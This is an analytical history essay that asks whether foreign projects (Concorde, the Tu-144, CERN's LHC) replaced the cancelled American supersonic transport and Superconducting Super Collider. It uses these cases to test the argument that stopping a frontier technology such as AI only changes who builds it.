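# Cancelled US megaprojects and whether foreign efforts carried their frontier

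## What would it mean for others to carry on a cancelled frontier?

The replacement claim is an argument against giving up the lead in a technology. If the leader stops, the argument runs, someone else does the work anyway, so stopping changes who leads and not what gets built. President Nixon relied on it in *Remarks Announcing Decision To Continue Development of the Supersonic Transport* (1969). A supersonic transport, or SST, is an airliner that cruises faster than sound. "The supersonic transport is going to be built," Nixon said, and the only open question was whether people would fly in American ones or in those of other nations. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, made the same argument about artificial intelligence. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic. If one company does not build powerful AI, he wrote, "others will do so nearly as fast",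 and if all the companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". (By September, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was proposing a coordinated slowdown himself.)

Nixon's version requires only that somebody eventually builds an SST. Amodei's also requires that the replacement arrive "nearly as fast", and this condition matters most because a replacement that comes fifteen years late leaves the world without the technology for those fifteen years.

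The claim is often accompanied by a simpler worry about national rank. When the Senate rejected funding for the SST, Nixon, in *Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* (1971), called the vote a severe blow to America's "continued leadership position" in aerospace. Clinton (1993), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, warned that abandoning a giant particle accelerator would signal that the country was "compromising its position of leadership in basic science". Both statements could be true even if nobody abroad built an equivalent machine, so neither is evidence that foreign projects replaced the cancelled ones.

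Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) disputes the common idea that technology follows an inevitable path, and points out that the world "barely pursues any technologies". It lists several, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy, that Grace guesses are valuable but that people have held back for reasons of safety or ethics. A post from the research group AI Impacts adds that many people building something fast does not prove that speed is in their interest, or that they would refuse to slow down. There is some historical evidence of how rivals behave after a leader withdraws, most of it from two American cancellations.

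Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build a supersonic airliner, Concorde. President Kennedy announced an American one in June 1963, and the Soviet Union started its own, the Tupolev Tu-144, the following month. The Tu-144 first flew in December 1968 and Concorde in March 1969. That September Nixon promised an American prototype in 1972 and commercial flights in 1978. Congress ended funding for the American airliner in March 1971. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003.

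In 1983 an advisory panel recommended that the US government build a particle accelerator called the Superconducting Super Collider, or SSC. A year later, as the historian Michael Riordan recounts in *A bridge too far* (2016), European physicists centred their long-range plans on a smaller machine at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Construction of the SSC began in Texas in 1991, but Congress cancelled it in October 1993. CERN's machine, the Large Hadron Collider or LHC, won final approval in 1996 and started up in 2008. In July 2012 CERN announced that its physicists had found the Higgs boson, a particle theorists had predicted in 1964.

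Here, the frontier means the best performance anyone has reached on a stated measure, such as passenger speed or collision energy. A follower is a country or organisation working towards the same frontier as the leader, whether behind it or level with it. Britain and France count as followers even though Concorde was flying before the Americans had built a prototype. The design target is the performance that a cancelled project's planners intended, which was 1,700 miles an hour for the SST, according to Nixon's announcement, and a collision energy of 40 TeV (trillions of electronvolts) for the SSC. A follower carries the frontier if it reaches or passes that target. Delay is the time between when the cancelled project was due to deliver and when a follower delivered something comparable. For the SST, delay is counted from 1978, when the aircraft was due in service, rather than from its cancellation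 in 1971.

### Flying faster than sound

An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. NASA's *What's the science of sound?* defines anything above Mach 1 as supersonic and puts the start of hypersonic flight at Mach 5. Sound travels more slowly through cold air, so Mach 1 is about 760 miles an hour at sea level but only about 660 at the heights where airliners cruise. Ordinary jets fly at around Mach 0.85. Nixon's 1,700 miles an hour is roughly Mach 2.6 at those heights.

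Pressure waves travel through air at the speed of sound. Ahead of an ordinary jet, they run forward and the air starts to part before the aircraft arrives. A supersonic aircraft outruns its own pressure waves, and they pile up into a shock wave, which NASA's *Sonic Booms* (2003) compares to the bow wave of a boat. The shock trails behind the aircraft in a cone, and people on the ground hear a boom as the edge of the cone sweeps over them. The cone follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, so everybody under that part of the route hears a boom, not just people near the point where it passes Mach 1. Bigger and heavier aircraft push aside more air and make stronger booms, which was a problem for a design meant to seat 250 passengers or more.

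Shock waves create extra resistance, called wave drag, and the engines have to burn more fuel to overcome it. A needle-shaped body and thin, swept-back wings reduce this drag, but wings of that shape lift poorly at take-off and landing speeds. Engines that suit slow flight are also wrong for fast flight, and an SST has to do both on every trip. The extra fuel leaves less weight for payload. Passengers and cargo could make up only about 6% of Concorde's weight, compared with about 20% for a Boeing 747.

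Heat sets a further limit. At these speeds the air warms the aircraft's skin, and ordinary aluminium alloys can withstand this only up to a little over Mach 2. Faster aircraft need titanium or a similar material, so building a Mach 2.6 airliner was a different engineering problem from building a slightly faster Concorde.

### Colliding protons

A proton collider sends two beams of protons round a ring in opposite directions and crosses them inside detectors. Part of the energy of a collision can turn into new particles, and heavier particles need more of it. CERN's *LHC the guide* (2018) explains the advantage of two beams by comparing collision energies. When the beams meet head-on, the collision energy is the sum of the two, so beams of 7 TeV each give 14 TeV. When one beam hits a stationary target, most of the energy carries the debris forward, and the energy available for new particles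 grows only with the square root of the beam energy. A 7 TeV proton striking a proton at rest provides about 0.11 TeV of usable energy. 1 TeV is only about the energy of motion of a flying mosquito, but a collider concentrates it in a space about a million million times smaller than the mosquito.

Magnets keep the beams on their curved path, and the faster the protons, the harder they are to bend. A University of Edinburgh lecture gives the working rule:

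p ≈ 0.3 × B × R

Here p is the momentum of a proton, B is the magnetic field in tesla, and R is the radius of the bend in metres. At these speeds, a proton's momentum matches its energy in GeV (thousandths of a TeV). The LHC's magnets are designed for 8.33 tesla, so a 7,000 GeV beam needs a radius of about 2,800 metres, or about 17.6 kilometres of bending track. Straight sections and other equipment take up the rest of the 27-kilometre ring.

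Reaching a higher energy therefore requires a longer tunnel or stronger magnets. The SSC's designers chose a longer tunnel, an 87-kilometre ring for beams of 20 TeV each. CERN already had a tunnel from an earlier accelerator and put its effort into the magnets. Holding a 20 TeV beam in that tunnel would require magnets of nearly 24 tesla, almost three times the LHC's design field. The SSC's design energy was therefore out of the LHC's reach from the start, whether or not the SSC was cancelled.

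A collider's performance depends on its luminosity as well as its energy. Luminosity measures how many collisions the machine can produce per second. It rises with the number of protons in the beams, and Brookhaven National Laboratory's *What is Luminosity?* explains that a smaller beam size also means more potential collisions. To get the number of events per second, physicists multiply the luminosity by the cross-section, which expresses how likely a given process is. For protons colliding at LHC energies, the cross-section is around 10⁻²⁵ square centimetres, so a luminosity of 10³⁴ per square centimetre per second produces about a billion collisions a second, the rate that CERN reports.

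Few of those collisions interest physicists, and a machine with higher luminosity produces more of the ones that do. High luminosity can also partly make up for lower energy. A proton is made of smaller particles that share its energy unevenly, and with enough collisions, a few will involve two particles that each carry an unusually large share. The LHC's design luminosity was ten times the SSC's, while its design energy was about a third. Whether the LHC carried on the SSC's frontier therefore depends on whether the frontier is measured by luminosity or energy.

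### Telling a replacement from a coincidence

Suppose Country A is building a telescope with a 30-metre mirror, due in 2010, and Country B has started on one with a 20-metre mirror, due in 2012. Country A cancels its telescope in 2005. Country B opens its telescope on schedule with the largest mirror in the world, and newspapers report that it has taken over. But if Country A had continued, the world would have had both telescopes. Country B's success therefore did not make up for any of the loss, and the world's largest mirror is ten metres smaller than it would have been.

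The answer would be different if Country B had privately planned to drop its telescope in 2006, as pointless beside a larger one, and kept going only because Country A withdrew. The 2012 opening would look the same from outside, but the cancellation would have caused it, and the telescope would have recovered part of the loss. If Country B's engineers had instead responded to the cancellation by enlarging the mirror to 30 metres, and the telescope had opened in 2014, it would have been a full replacement, four years late.

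These stories differ in what would have happened without the cancellation. Nobody can observe that, but treaties, budgets and plans from before the cancellation are the best available evidence, and they help answer five questions about any follower.

1. Did it reach the design target? The measure has to be the one that the cancelled project was supposed to advance. Otherwise almost any later success can pass for a replacement.

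2. How late was it? A follower can match the target and still refute "nearly as fast".

3. Was its project under way before the cancellation? In both main cases it was. Kennedy's programme was itself a reply to Concorde, "spurred by competition from across the Atlantic", in words of his that appear in Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. CERN's plan was nine years old when Congress ended the SSC.

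4. Did the cancellation speed it up or slow it down? Either is possible. With the SSC gone, the LHC was the only candidate left for a new high-energy machine of its kind, as CERN's *Superconducting Super Collider project cancelled* records, and Riordan writes that serious design work on it "ramped up" afterwards. But a rival is also a reason to hurry. Kennedy's reply to Concorde shows how much public money competition can release, and a follower whose competitor has left may find its own treasury less generous.

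5. Did it then go further? Matching one cancelled machine is a smaller achievement than keeping a field moving. The LHC went into a long shutdown in mid-2026, and according to CERN's *HiLumi LHC* the upgraded machine should be running in mid-2030. The aim is to raise the total number of collisions tenfold over the original design, which advances the frontier in luminosity and leaves collision energy roughly where it was.

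The replacement claim can be true even if the cancellation caused nothing. If a follower was always going to hit the target on time, the leader's exit changed only which country's machine did it, as Nixon said. A case where work abroad had already begun shows that a rival with a treaty, a budget and a half-built machine tends to carry on, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone would start from nothing to fill a gap.

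Based on these answers, each case has one of three outcomes. In a replacement at the same level, a follower reaches the design target, so the frontier is only delayed. In a partial replacement, a follower advances the frontier but stops short of the target, or meets it on one measure and misses it on another. In the third outcome, no one reaches the target. Each verdict needs a date, because a target unmet in 2026 may be met by 2050.

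An unreached target is the hardest of these to interpret. Restraint may have spread, so that nobody else wanted to build the thing once the leader had given it up. Perhaps only the leader could have paid for it. The target may also have been a poor one that would have failed under the leader too, in which case the world lost very little from the cancellation. And sometimes a valuable technology goes undeveloped even though nobody has cancelled it. Grace gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

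## Why did the United States cancel its supersonic airliner?

On 4 June 1963 Pan American World Airways took options on six Concordes. The next day President Kennedy told graduates of the Air Force Academy that the government would help industry build an airliner "superior to that being built in any country in the world". In private, according to HistoryNet, he said "We'll beat that bastard de Gaulle", referring to the French president, who was pushing Concorde hardest.

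The proposal Kennedy sent to Congress described a fairly modest aircraft. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's book *Advice and Dissent*, lists its main features: a weight of 350,000 pounds, a range of 4,000 miles, a speed above Mach 2.2, and engines no louder than existing jets'. It also had to cost about as much to run as an ordinary jet. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates the proposal used, had already concluded that there was "no economic justification for an SST program". Kennedy capped the government's share at $750 million and named three dangers that might justify changing or ending the project: unsolved technical problems, poor economics, and sonic booms that the public would not accept.

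The Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) opened a design competition that August and at first asked for an aircraft similar to Concorde. In December, two financial advisers, Eugene Black and Stanley Osborne, told President Johnson that it made no sense to build an aircraft only slightly better than Concorde. In 1964 Johnson accepted that Concorde would reach the market first and committed the country to a much larger and faster machine. Bell (1974), in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, treats this response as one of the two decisions that most shaped the project's fate. The government also agreed to pay 90% of the development costs, up from the 75% Kennedy had proposed.

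On the last day of 1966, the FAA chose Boeing to build the airframe and General Electric to build the engines. Boeing had beaten Lockheed with a "swing wing", which spread out for take-off and landing and swept back for supersonic flight. But each wing hung on a single pivot that had to carry enormous loads, and the weight of the bearings and reinforcement reduced the payload. Boeing abandoned the design during 1968, and in January 1969 it proposed a fixed, roughly triangular wing much like the one in Lockheed's losing design. The change delayed airline service by years, to 1978. Concorde's builders were then still aiming for 1972, according to American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde*.

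*Supersonic Cruise Technology* (McLean, 1985) gives the planned cruising speed of Boeing's airliner, the 2707, as Mach 2.7, or nearly 1,800 miles an hour. Bell gives its capacity as 298 passengers, and published figures for the different versions range from 234 to 300. The design weight had grown to 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's figure, largely because a bigger aircraft could spread its costs over more seats. An unnamed official had described the choice between lower costs and a weaker sonic boom to *The New York Times* in 1966: "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

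Twenty-six airlines had ordered 122 of the aircraft, but the orders were weak evidence of demand because the airlines had risked very little. When the FAA began taking orders in 1963, a place in the delivery queue cost $100,000 per aircraft, and by 1971 the expected price was close to $40 million.

By early 1971 Boeing had a full-scale mock-up and two unfinished prototypes, neither of which it expected to fly before 1972. The government had spent $864 million, according to a March 1971 NZPA-Reuter dispatch. Finishing and testing both prototypes by the end of 1973 would take $350 million on top of that year's budget. In 1969 a panel of technical experts had told Nixon that preparing the aircraft for production would cost $3 billion to $5 billion beyond the cost of the prototypes.

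### The votes

Congress changed its mind quickly. In December 1969 the Senate voted 58 to 22 against removing the SST's funding. On 3 December 1970 it voted 52 to 41 to remove all $290 million that the administration wanted for the year. The House still supported the project, and after a filibuster the two chambers agreed to keep paying for it until the end of March and to hold a separate vote before then.

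The House voted first, on 18 March 1971, and ended the funding by 217 to 203 in Bell's count from the Congressional Record. (The League of Conservation Voters' *1971 Scorecard Vote* (1971) has 217 to 204, and The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* has 215 to 204.) A new rule that made each member's vote public may have helped the opponents. In earlier years the House had decided such amendments by counting members without recording their names, so a member could quietly support the SST while claiming to be neutral.

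On 24 March the Senate refused to restore the money by 51 votes to 46, according to the official tally in Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. The margin was five votes, although some popular accounts say that the project died by one. Time's *How the SST Died* reported that a head count before the vote was closer, with 49 senators against, 47 in favour and two undecided, and Vice President Agnew ready to break a tie.

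Supporters then looked for private money. William Magruder, who ran the programme for the government, approached banks in New York and California but called the chances "extremely remote". An American television network reported that Japanese industry had offered $1 billion for the whole project, which officials in Tokyo denied. Boeing's head of the programme told a reporter that the company was out of the project.

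On 12 May the House made one more attempt to save the project, voting 201 to 195 to spend $85 million on continuing development instead of on closing it down, according to Voteview. The Senate rejected the plan a week later by 58 to 37, according to the official roll call and The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971), printed two days after the Senate vote. HistoryNet gives the count as 58 to 39. The Senate then approved termination payments by 92 to 3. NASA researched supersonic cruising flight from 1973 to 1981 for about $10 million a year, but no American company built the airliner.

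### Money, noise and the ozone layer

Primack and von Hippel point out that all three dangers Kennedy had identified had come true by 1969, and Nixon's own advisers told him so. He ordered two reviews that year. A committee of senior officials doubted that the aircraft could compete with ordinary jets, and a panel of outside experts led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending the contracts. Nixon continued the program anyway, and his administration kept the Garwin report secret until August 1971.

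The economic case did not improve. The SST would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a Boeing 747, which was already in service. Fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, published statements opposing the project. Supporters replied that cancelling it would waste the $800 million already spent. Paul Samuelson, another economist, told senators that by the same logic the case for continuing would be even stronger once they had wasted $1.8 billion.

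The sonic boom made the economics worse. In 1964 the FAA had military jets fly over Oklahoma City at supersonic speed 1,254 times in five months. The booms averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot and brought more than 15,000 complaints, though 73% of the residents polled at the end thought they could learn to live with them. Boeing's final design would have produced booms of about 2 pounds per square foot while cruising and 3.5 while accelerating. In April 1970 the FAA announced it intended to ban civil supersonic flight over the United States. The ban would confine the SST's main advantage, its speed, to ocean routes, but many of the FAA's own sales forecasts had assumed that the aircraft would fly supersonically over land.

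Garwin gave the campaign its most famous number when he testified that one SST would make as much airport noise as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. The SST's engines would reach 125 decibels to the side of the runway, compared with 108 for a jumbo jet that met the new noise standard. Every 10 decibels means ten times the sound power, so a gap of 17 means about fifty times. But people hear an extra 10 decibels as roughly a doubling of loudness, so the SST would have sounded a little over three times as loud. Karl Kryter, who had devised the noise scale, thought Garwin's comparison was overkill but still considered the increase unacceptable. Boeing could answer that its aircraft would climb steeply and be quieter than a 707 for people directly under the flight path. But reducing the noise at the sides would have added nearly 50,000 pounds to the aircraft, about as much as its payload.

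Fears for the upper atmosphere rested on much weaker evidence. Russell Train, the chairman of Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality, warned in May 1970 that 500 supersonic airliners could eventually raise the water content of the air at their cruising height by 50 to 100%. This might warm the surface and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The physicist James McDonald estimated that the ozone loss would cause 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. William Kellogg, an atmospheric scientist who supported the project, replied that a person moving from Washington to mile-high Boulder, Colorado, would experience about the same loss. Nobody could settle the matter without flying a large fleet for years. Supporters argued that two prototypes could do no harm and would help answer the question, but a planned test programme of 100 flying hours was unlikely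 to reveal much about the effects of 500 aircraft.

Other opponents objected to the subsidy. Senator William Proxmire, who had opposed the SST since 1963, called it a step towards nationalising the aircraft industry. By 1970 the Vietnam War was straining the budget, and several members of Congress who liked the idea of the SST wanted to spend the money on trains and city transport first.

To find out which of these reasons decided the outcome, Bell wrote to nearly 400 members of Congress in 1974 and received 114 useful answers. Supporters tended to blame the environmentalists. But among members who had switched from supporting the SST to opposing it, more gave economic reasons than environmental ones. The answers are far from conclusive, because they came three years after the decision and from fewer than a third of those he asked. Still, Primack and von Hippel reach a similar view, that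 the project lost its majority mainly over spending priorities. Bell concludes that neither set of opponents could have won alone, which seems right. Environmental campaigners had made an obscure budget item a national issue, and doubts about the cost then brought in members who cared little about ozone.

### "Someone was going to build it"

The phrase comes from Representative Jim Wright of Texas, who explained to Bell why he had moved from opposing the SST to supporting it. He reasoned that if Americans were going to buy supersonic airliners anyway, the money might as well stay in the country. American firms had built 84% of the airliners flying outside the communist countries, and Magruder's office warned that this share would drop by 15 percentage points if Concorde and the other new European airliners succeeded. Treasury Secretary John Connally told senators that an American SST could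 improve the trade balance by up to $22 billion over twenty years. A group backed by unions and aerospace companies bought newspaper advertisements showing the Tu-144 with the caption "the best that rubles could buy".

Some supporters also argued that an American aircraft would be cleaner than a foreign one. Senator Charles Mathias said in December 1970 that the United States could build a model that met "the most rigorous standards of environmental protection". James McClure, then a congressman from Idaho, later told Bell that he had supported the SST reluctantly, because the other countries building one did not share America's concern about the damage. This was a serious argument, but it did not suit the Boeing 2707, which was far heavier than Concorde. The FAA had also accepted a louder boom and chosen General Electric's engine over a quieter one from Pratt & Whitney. Representative John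 Seiberling of Ohio suggested a different way to deal with foreign aircraft. His resolution, which did not pass, called for an international conference on the environmental problems and a suspension of SST development until governments had resolved them.

Most opponents argued that Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144, which were already flying, would lose money, so there was no market to lose. They did not claim that Britain, France and the Soviet Union would stop their programmes. A panel in Nixon's 1969 review had found Concorde's prospects very doubtful because of its noise and running costs, six months before Nixon declared that the SST was "going to be built". Samuelson called Concorde a lemon. Critics also attacked the trade figures, arguing that faster flights would encourage Americans to travel and spend their money abroad. Friedman said that the government was relying on "demonstrable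 fallacies".

A second answer was that the United States could wait. Representative H. R. Gross of Iowa suggested in 1968 that the British and French should take the risks, and that Americans could copy the design if it worked. Britain's Comet was a precedent. It had entered service as the first jet airliner in 1952, more than six years before the Boeing 707, but after a series of crashes it lost the market to American jets. Supporters of the SST had used the same history to argue that a better aircraft could arrive late and still win the market.

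A few people on each side agreed on what would change their minds. The economist Henry Wallich saw a strong case for banning supersonic airliners, but thought the United States should go ahead if Concorde proved viable. He added that a delay might lose part of the market but produce a better aircraft for less money. Paul Volcker, then a Treasury official, believed that an American SST would harm the balance of payments, but said that a successful foreign one would change his view. For them, the dispute depended on how well Concorde would sell. Even if Nixon was right that someone would build an SST, that alone did not give Congress a reason to pay for another.

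People at the time also disagreed about how the American withdrawal would affect the foreign projects. Mary Goldring, business editor of *The Economist*, had told Congress in 1970 that Britain would have left the Concorde project years earlier if it had considered only the costs. An international treaty, 60,000 jobs and the fear of losing face kept it in, and none of these depended on what Boeing did. But *Supersonic flight*, an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* on 30 March 1971, predicted that the vote in Washington would encourage opponents in Britain and France. It also questioned whether Americans who had rejected their own SST partly on environmental grounds would let a foreign one land at their airports. Without the Atlantic routes, Concorde had no other market large enough to pay for a fleet.

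## What did Concorde and the Tu-144 achieve?

The Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968 and Concorde on 2 March 1969. Both had passed Mach 2 by the end of 1970. Congress stopped the American SST only in March 1971, so the cancellation cannot explain why either aircraft existed. It may still have affected how many Concordes the airlines bought and whether anyone built a faster successor.

### Why Britain stayed in

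A British government committee on supersonic airliners first met in November 1956. In March 1959 it recommended building a 150-seat aircraft that could cross the Atlantic at Mach 1.8 or more, and a smaller, slower one for shorter routes. McLean quotes the aviation minister, Duncan Sandys, as saying, "It may pay. It may not pay, but we cannot afford to stay out." Britain had already lost the market for jet airliners after the Comet crashes, and Sandys feared that missing the next generation would finish the industry.

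The British first looked for an American partner. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002) uses cabinet papers to show that ministers approved further design work in July 1960 mainly to strengthen their position in talks with Washington. The talks failed, largely because the Americans wanted a steel aircraft that flew at around Mach 3 and the British wanted a light-alloy Mach 2 aircraft. Meanwhile, the French company Sud Aviation had arrived at much the same design as the British.

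The British cabinet approved Concorde in November 1962, more from fear of being left behind than because of any profit forecast. Officials expected development to cost £150 million to £170 million and thought the makers could sell at least 150 aircraft. Even so, the ministers who had studied the project thought it could not be justified on normal economic grounds. Henry Brooke, a Treasury minister, worried that neither the manufacturers nor BOAC, the state long-distance airline, would put in any of their own money. But R. A. Butler, who chaired the study, warned that staying out while other countries went ahead could mean "contracting out of the large passenger aircraft business".

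Britain and France signed a treaty on 29 November 1962 to share the work, spending and proceeds of Concorde equally. Its seven short articles, reproduced in Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty* (1962), include no provision for either country to leave. In July, the draft had covered only further studies, for which the Treasury would allow £50,000. By early November it covered designing an aircraft, and by the end of the month it also covered producing one.

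Within two years British ministers were looking for a way to withdraw from the project. The National Archives' *Briefing notes for the Prime Minister* (1964), which officials wrote for Alec Douglas-Home that June, put the cost at £275 million or more, nearly as much as two Channel Tunnels. Douglas-Home's Conservative cabinet decided that it could not withdraw for the moment, for political reasons, and planned another review. Labour won the October election, inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit, and tried to cancel Concorde along with other costly prestige projects (Johnman and Lynch, *A Treaty too Far*, 2002). Ten days after taking office, it announced that it wanted to re-examine the aircraft, but the French refused to abandon it.

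The treaty did not impose heavy penalties for cancellation, though some accounts say it did. In November 1964 Roy Jenkins, the new aviation minister, told Parliament that the agreement made no provision for indemnities (Hansard, 1964). But Harold Wilson, the prime minister, later wrote that France could have taken Britain to the International Court and would almost certainly have won. Britain would then have owed half the cost of the project, which officials put at £190 million, and had no aircraft. Britain also still hoped to join the European Economic Community, and President de Gaulle had already vetoed its entry once. In January 1965 Jenkins announced that Britain would stand by the treaty.

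British ministers kept their doubts, and by 1968 Wilson and his colleagues privately considered the aircraft an enormously expensive folly, according to cabinet papers described in Kossoff's *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde* (1999). The French government had no such misgivings. The CIA's secret report *The Supersonic Transport Race* (1967) explained that de Gaulle wanted to prove that Europe could build an aircraft industry strong enough to survive American competition. France had almost no public debate about the money. By early 1973 the project employed about 45,000 people. This supports what Mary Goldring told Congress in 1970, that Britain would have left years earlier if it had considered only the costs.

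Those costs kept rising. The CIA put the projected total at $450 million in 1962, almost $800 million by late 1964 and $1.4 billion by March 1967. McLean gives about $4 billion by 1977. Inflation accounts for some of the increase, but the partnership also added to the cost. Each country had its own assembly line, and engineers spent nearly two years on a separate medium-range version before the partners dropped it. The aircraft also kept getting heavier, which forced several redesigns.

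### What Concorde could do

Concorde's designers shaped its wing to work in both slow and fast flight. The wing was a long, slender triangle with curved edges. At low speed the aircraft flew with its nose high, and air spilling over the front edges rolled up into a vortex above each side of the wing. The low pressure inside these vortices produced extra lift. Concorde could therefore take off and land at acceptable speeds without the moving wings that Boeing had tried and abandoned.

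The engines needed air moving slower than sound even when the aircraft was flying at Mach 2. Movable ramps inside each intake slowed the incoming air by about 1,000 miles an hour over 14 feet. The centre of lift also moves towards the tail as an aircraft goes supersonic, so Concorde pumped fuel towards the tail to stay balanced. Tilting the control surfaces would also have balanced it, but would have added drag, and with 2% less range Concorde could not have crossed the Atlantic.

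Concorde was originally meant to cruise at Mach 2.2, but its designers reduced this to just over Mach 2, or about 1,350 miles an hour, to make the aluminium structure last longer. It carried around 100 passengers on Atlantic flights. It never approached the Mach 2.7 and nearly 300 seats that Boeing had planned, but it carried passengers at twice the speed of sound on a regular timetable, which no other airliner has done for more than a few months.

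Concorde's passenger flights began on 21 January 1976, more than four years after the original target of mid-1971. Air France flew from Paris to Rio de Janeiro via Dakar, and British Airways, which had replaced BOAC, flew from London to Bahrain. Both airlines added Washington that May and New York in late 1977. Concorde roughly halved the time of an Atlantic crossing. According to McLean, it carried 400,000 passengers in its first three years, and by its sixth year the fleet had spent nearly 100,000 hours in passenger service without a serious accident.

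Concorde failed as a business. Britain and France built 20, including prototypes and development aircraft, and only 14 went into airline service. Air France and British Airways, both state-owned at the time, were the only buyers. In 1973 the makers had said they needed at least 150 sales to break even. The busiest Atlantic routes were modestly profitable by the mid-1980s, but the two governments never recovered their development costs. By the end of the century a round trip cost about $10,000.

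On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde ran over a strip of metal while taking off from Paris. A tyre burst, and a piece of it hit the wing and ruptured a fuel tank. The aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. Flights resumed in November 2001, but Air France and British Airways both retired Concorde in 2003. *Last flight of the Concorde*, published by AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, attributes the retirement partly to the lasting effect of the crash and partly to the fall in demand for air travel after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

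### Why the Tu-144 did not last

In 1963 the Soviet government told the Tupolev design bureau that its airliner, the Tu-144, had to fly before Concorde, although the British and French had started earlier. According to FlightGlobal, the bureau drew more than 1,000 specialists from other aircraft programmes and flew the Tu-144 two months before Concorde. The Tu-144 was slightly bigger and faster than Concorde and met its target of carrying 120 passengers at Mach 2.35.

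The Tu-144 could fly only about 3,500 kilometres, a little over half the distance its specification required. Its engines needed afterburners throughout supersonic flight. Afterburners add thrust by injecting extra fuel into the exhaust, but they burn fuel very quickly. Concorde used them only for take-off and to accelerate through the speed of sound. A Tu-144 flying from Moscow to Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East, would have had to stop to refuel, which would have cancelled out the time saved.

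On 3 June 1973 the second production Tu-144 broke up during a display at the Paris Air Show, killing all six crew members and eight people in the town below. Nobody published an official explanation. Tupolev sources maintained that the crew had swerved to avoid a French fighter that was taking photographs. Ilya Grinberg, an American professor who studies Soviet aviation, told CNN that the crew had exceeded the aircraft's stress limits while trying to outdo Concorde's display. The structure may also have been weaker than its designers believed. In a laboratory test in 1976, another Tu-144 airframe cracked at 70% of the load it was supposed to withstand.

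The Soviet airline Aeroflot began flying mail and freight in the Tu-144 from Moscow to Alma-Ata, in Kazakhstan, in December 1975. It began carrying passengers on 1 November 1977. The weekly flights were mostly half-empty, and the cabin was so noisy that some passengers passed written notes to each other. Over 102 freight and passenger flights, crews recorded more than 226 failures, 80 of them in the air. The chief designer, Alexei Tupolev, personally checked the aircraft before each departure from Moscow.

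In May 1978 a new version of the Tu-144 with more efficient engines caught fire on a test flight, and two engineers died in the emergency landing. Aeroflot stopped carrying passengers on the plane about a week later. In seven months the Tu-144 had carried about 3,200 passengers, fewer than 1% of the number Concorde carried in its first three years. Published counts of its passenger services range from 55 one-way flights to 55 round trips. Freight flights continued for a time, and the government formally ended the programme in 1983, after Tupolev had built 16 aircraft.

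The fire probably triggered the end of passenger service without being the main cause. Tupolev's engineers thought the fault was easy to fix. Grinberg blames a loss of interest among Soviet leaders and Aeroflot's managers, who had no real economic reason to use the aircraft on domestic routes. By 1976 Aeroflot was already promoting the Ilyushin Il-86, an ordinary jet that carried many more people at a much lower cost per seat. The CIA had noticed in 1967 that Aeroflot expected to need only 10 or 20 supersonic airliners and that the Soviet Union was not seriously seeking foreign orders. The main purpose was prestige, and the Tu-144 had gained much of that by 1969 by being the first supersonic airliner to fly.

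There is little sign that the American withdrawal affected the Tu-144 programme, which continued for 12 years after the vote in Congress. By then, its obvious rival was Concorde.

### Did the American withdrawal help or hurt Concorde?

Until it was cancelled, the Boeing project clearly influenced Concorde. When Jenkins confirmed in January 1965 that Britain would stay, he added that its plans depended partly on "the rate at which the Americans are proceeding behind us" (Hansard, 1965). The French thought Concorde had to enter service two and a half to three years before the American aircraft to win a reasonable share of the market, so they refused to consider a larger version until the first one was in service. The British wanted more seats and more powerful engines because they doubted that a small Concorde could compete with Boeing. The race probably made Concorde smaller than it would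 otherwise have been, and it gave both governments a reason to hurry.

In theory, Boeing's departure helped Concorde and the Tu-144. In March 1967 airlines held options on 72 Concordes and at least 115 Boeing SSTs, and many held options on both. An option reserved a place in the production queue without committing the airline to buy. Concorde's delays had reduced its expected lead over the American aircraft, due in 1978, to two years, which was less than the French thought they needed. After 1971 Concorde had no competitor outside the Soviet Union.

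Concorde sold only to the British and French national airlines. The sales manager for the British half of the project had predicted that airlines would take options on 200 Concordes by 1975 and possibly 400 by 1980. He assumed a ban on supersonic flight over land, a 25% surcharge on tickets, and a strong American competitor within three years of Concorde's arrival, and he called these assumptions pessimistic. The American competitor never arrived, but sales still fell far short of his forecast.

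Competition among the airlines explains part of the collapse. Many had taken options because they could not risk a rival offering flights twice as fast as theirs. On 31 January 1973 Pan Am announced it was giving up its seven options, and within minutes TWA said it planned to let its six expire. Time pointed out that Japan Air Lines no longer needed its three, since it would not have to compete with supersonic American airlines across the Pacific. If Boeing's aircraft had still been on the way, some of these airlines might have kept their Concorde options as insurance, so the American withdrawal could have lost Concorde some customers as well as removing a competitor.

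This effect was probably small, because Pan Am's reasons concerned its own losses and Concorde's economics, which continuing the American SST program would not have changed. The airline had lost $150 million since 1968. Concorde's makers were asking $46 million for an aircraft with 108 to 128 seats, while a Boeing 747 with 375 seats cost $25 million, so each Concorde seat cost roughly five to six times as much. Pan Am calculated that Concorde would burn two to three times as much fuel per passenger and that fares might have to be up to 20% above first class. It doubted that enough people would pay this to save three hours between New York and Paris.

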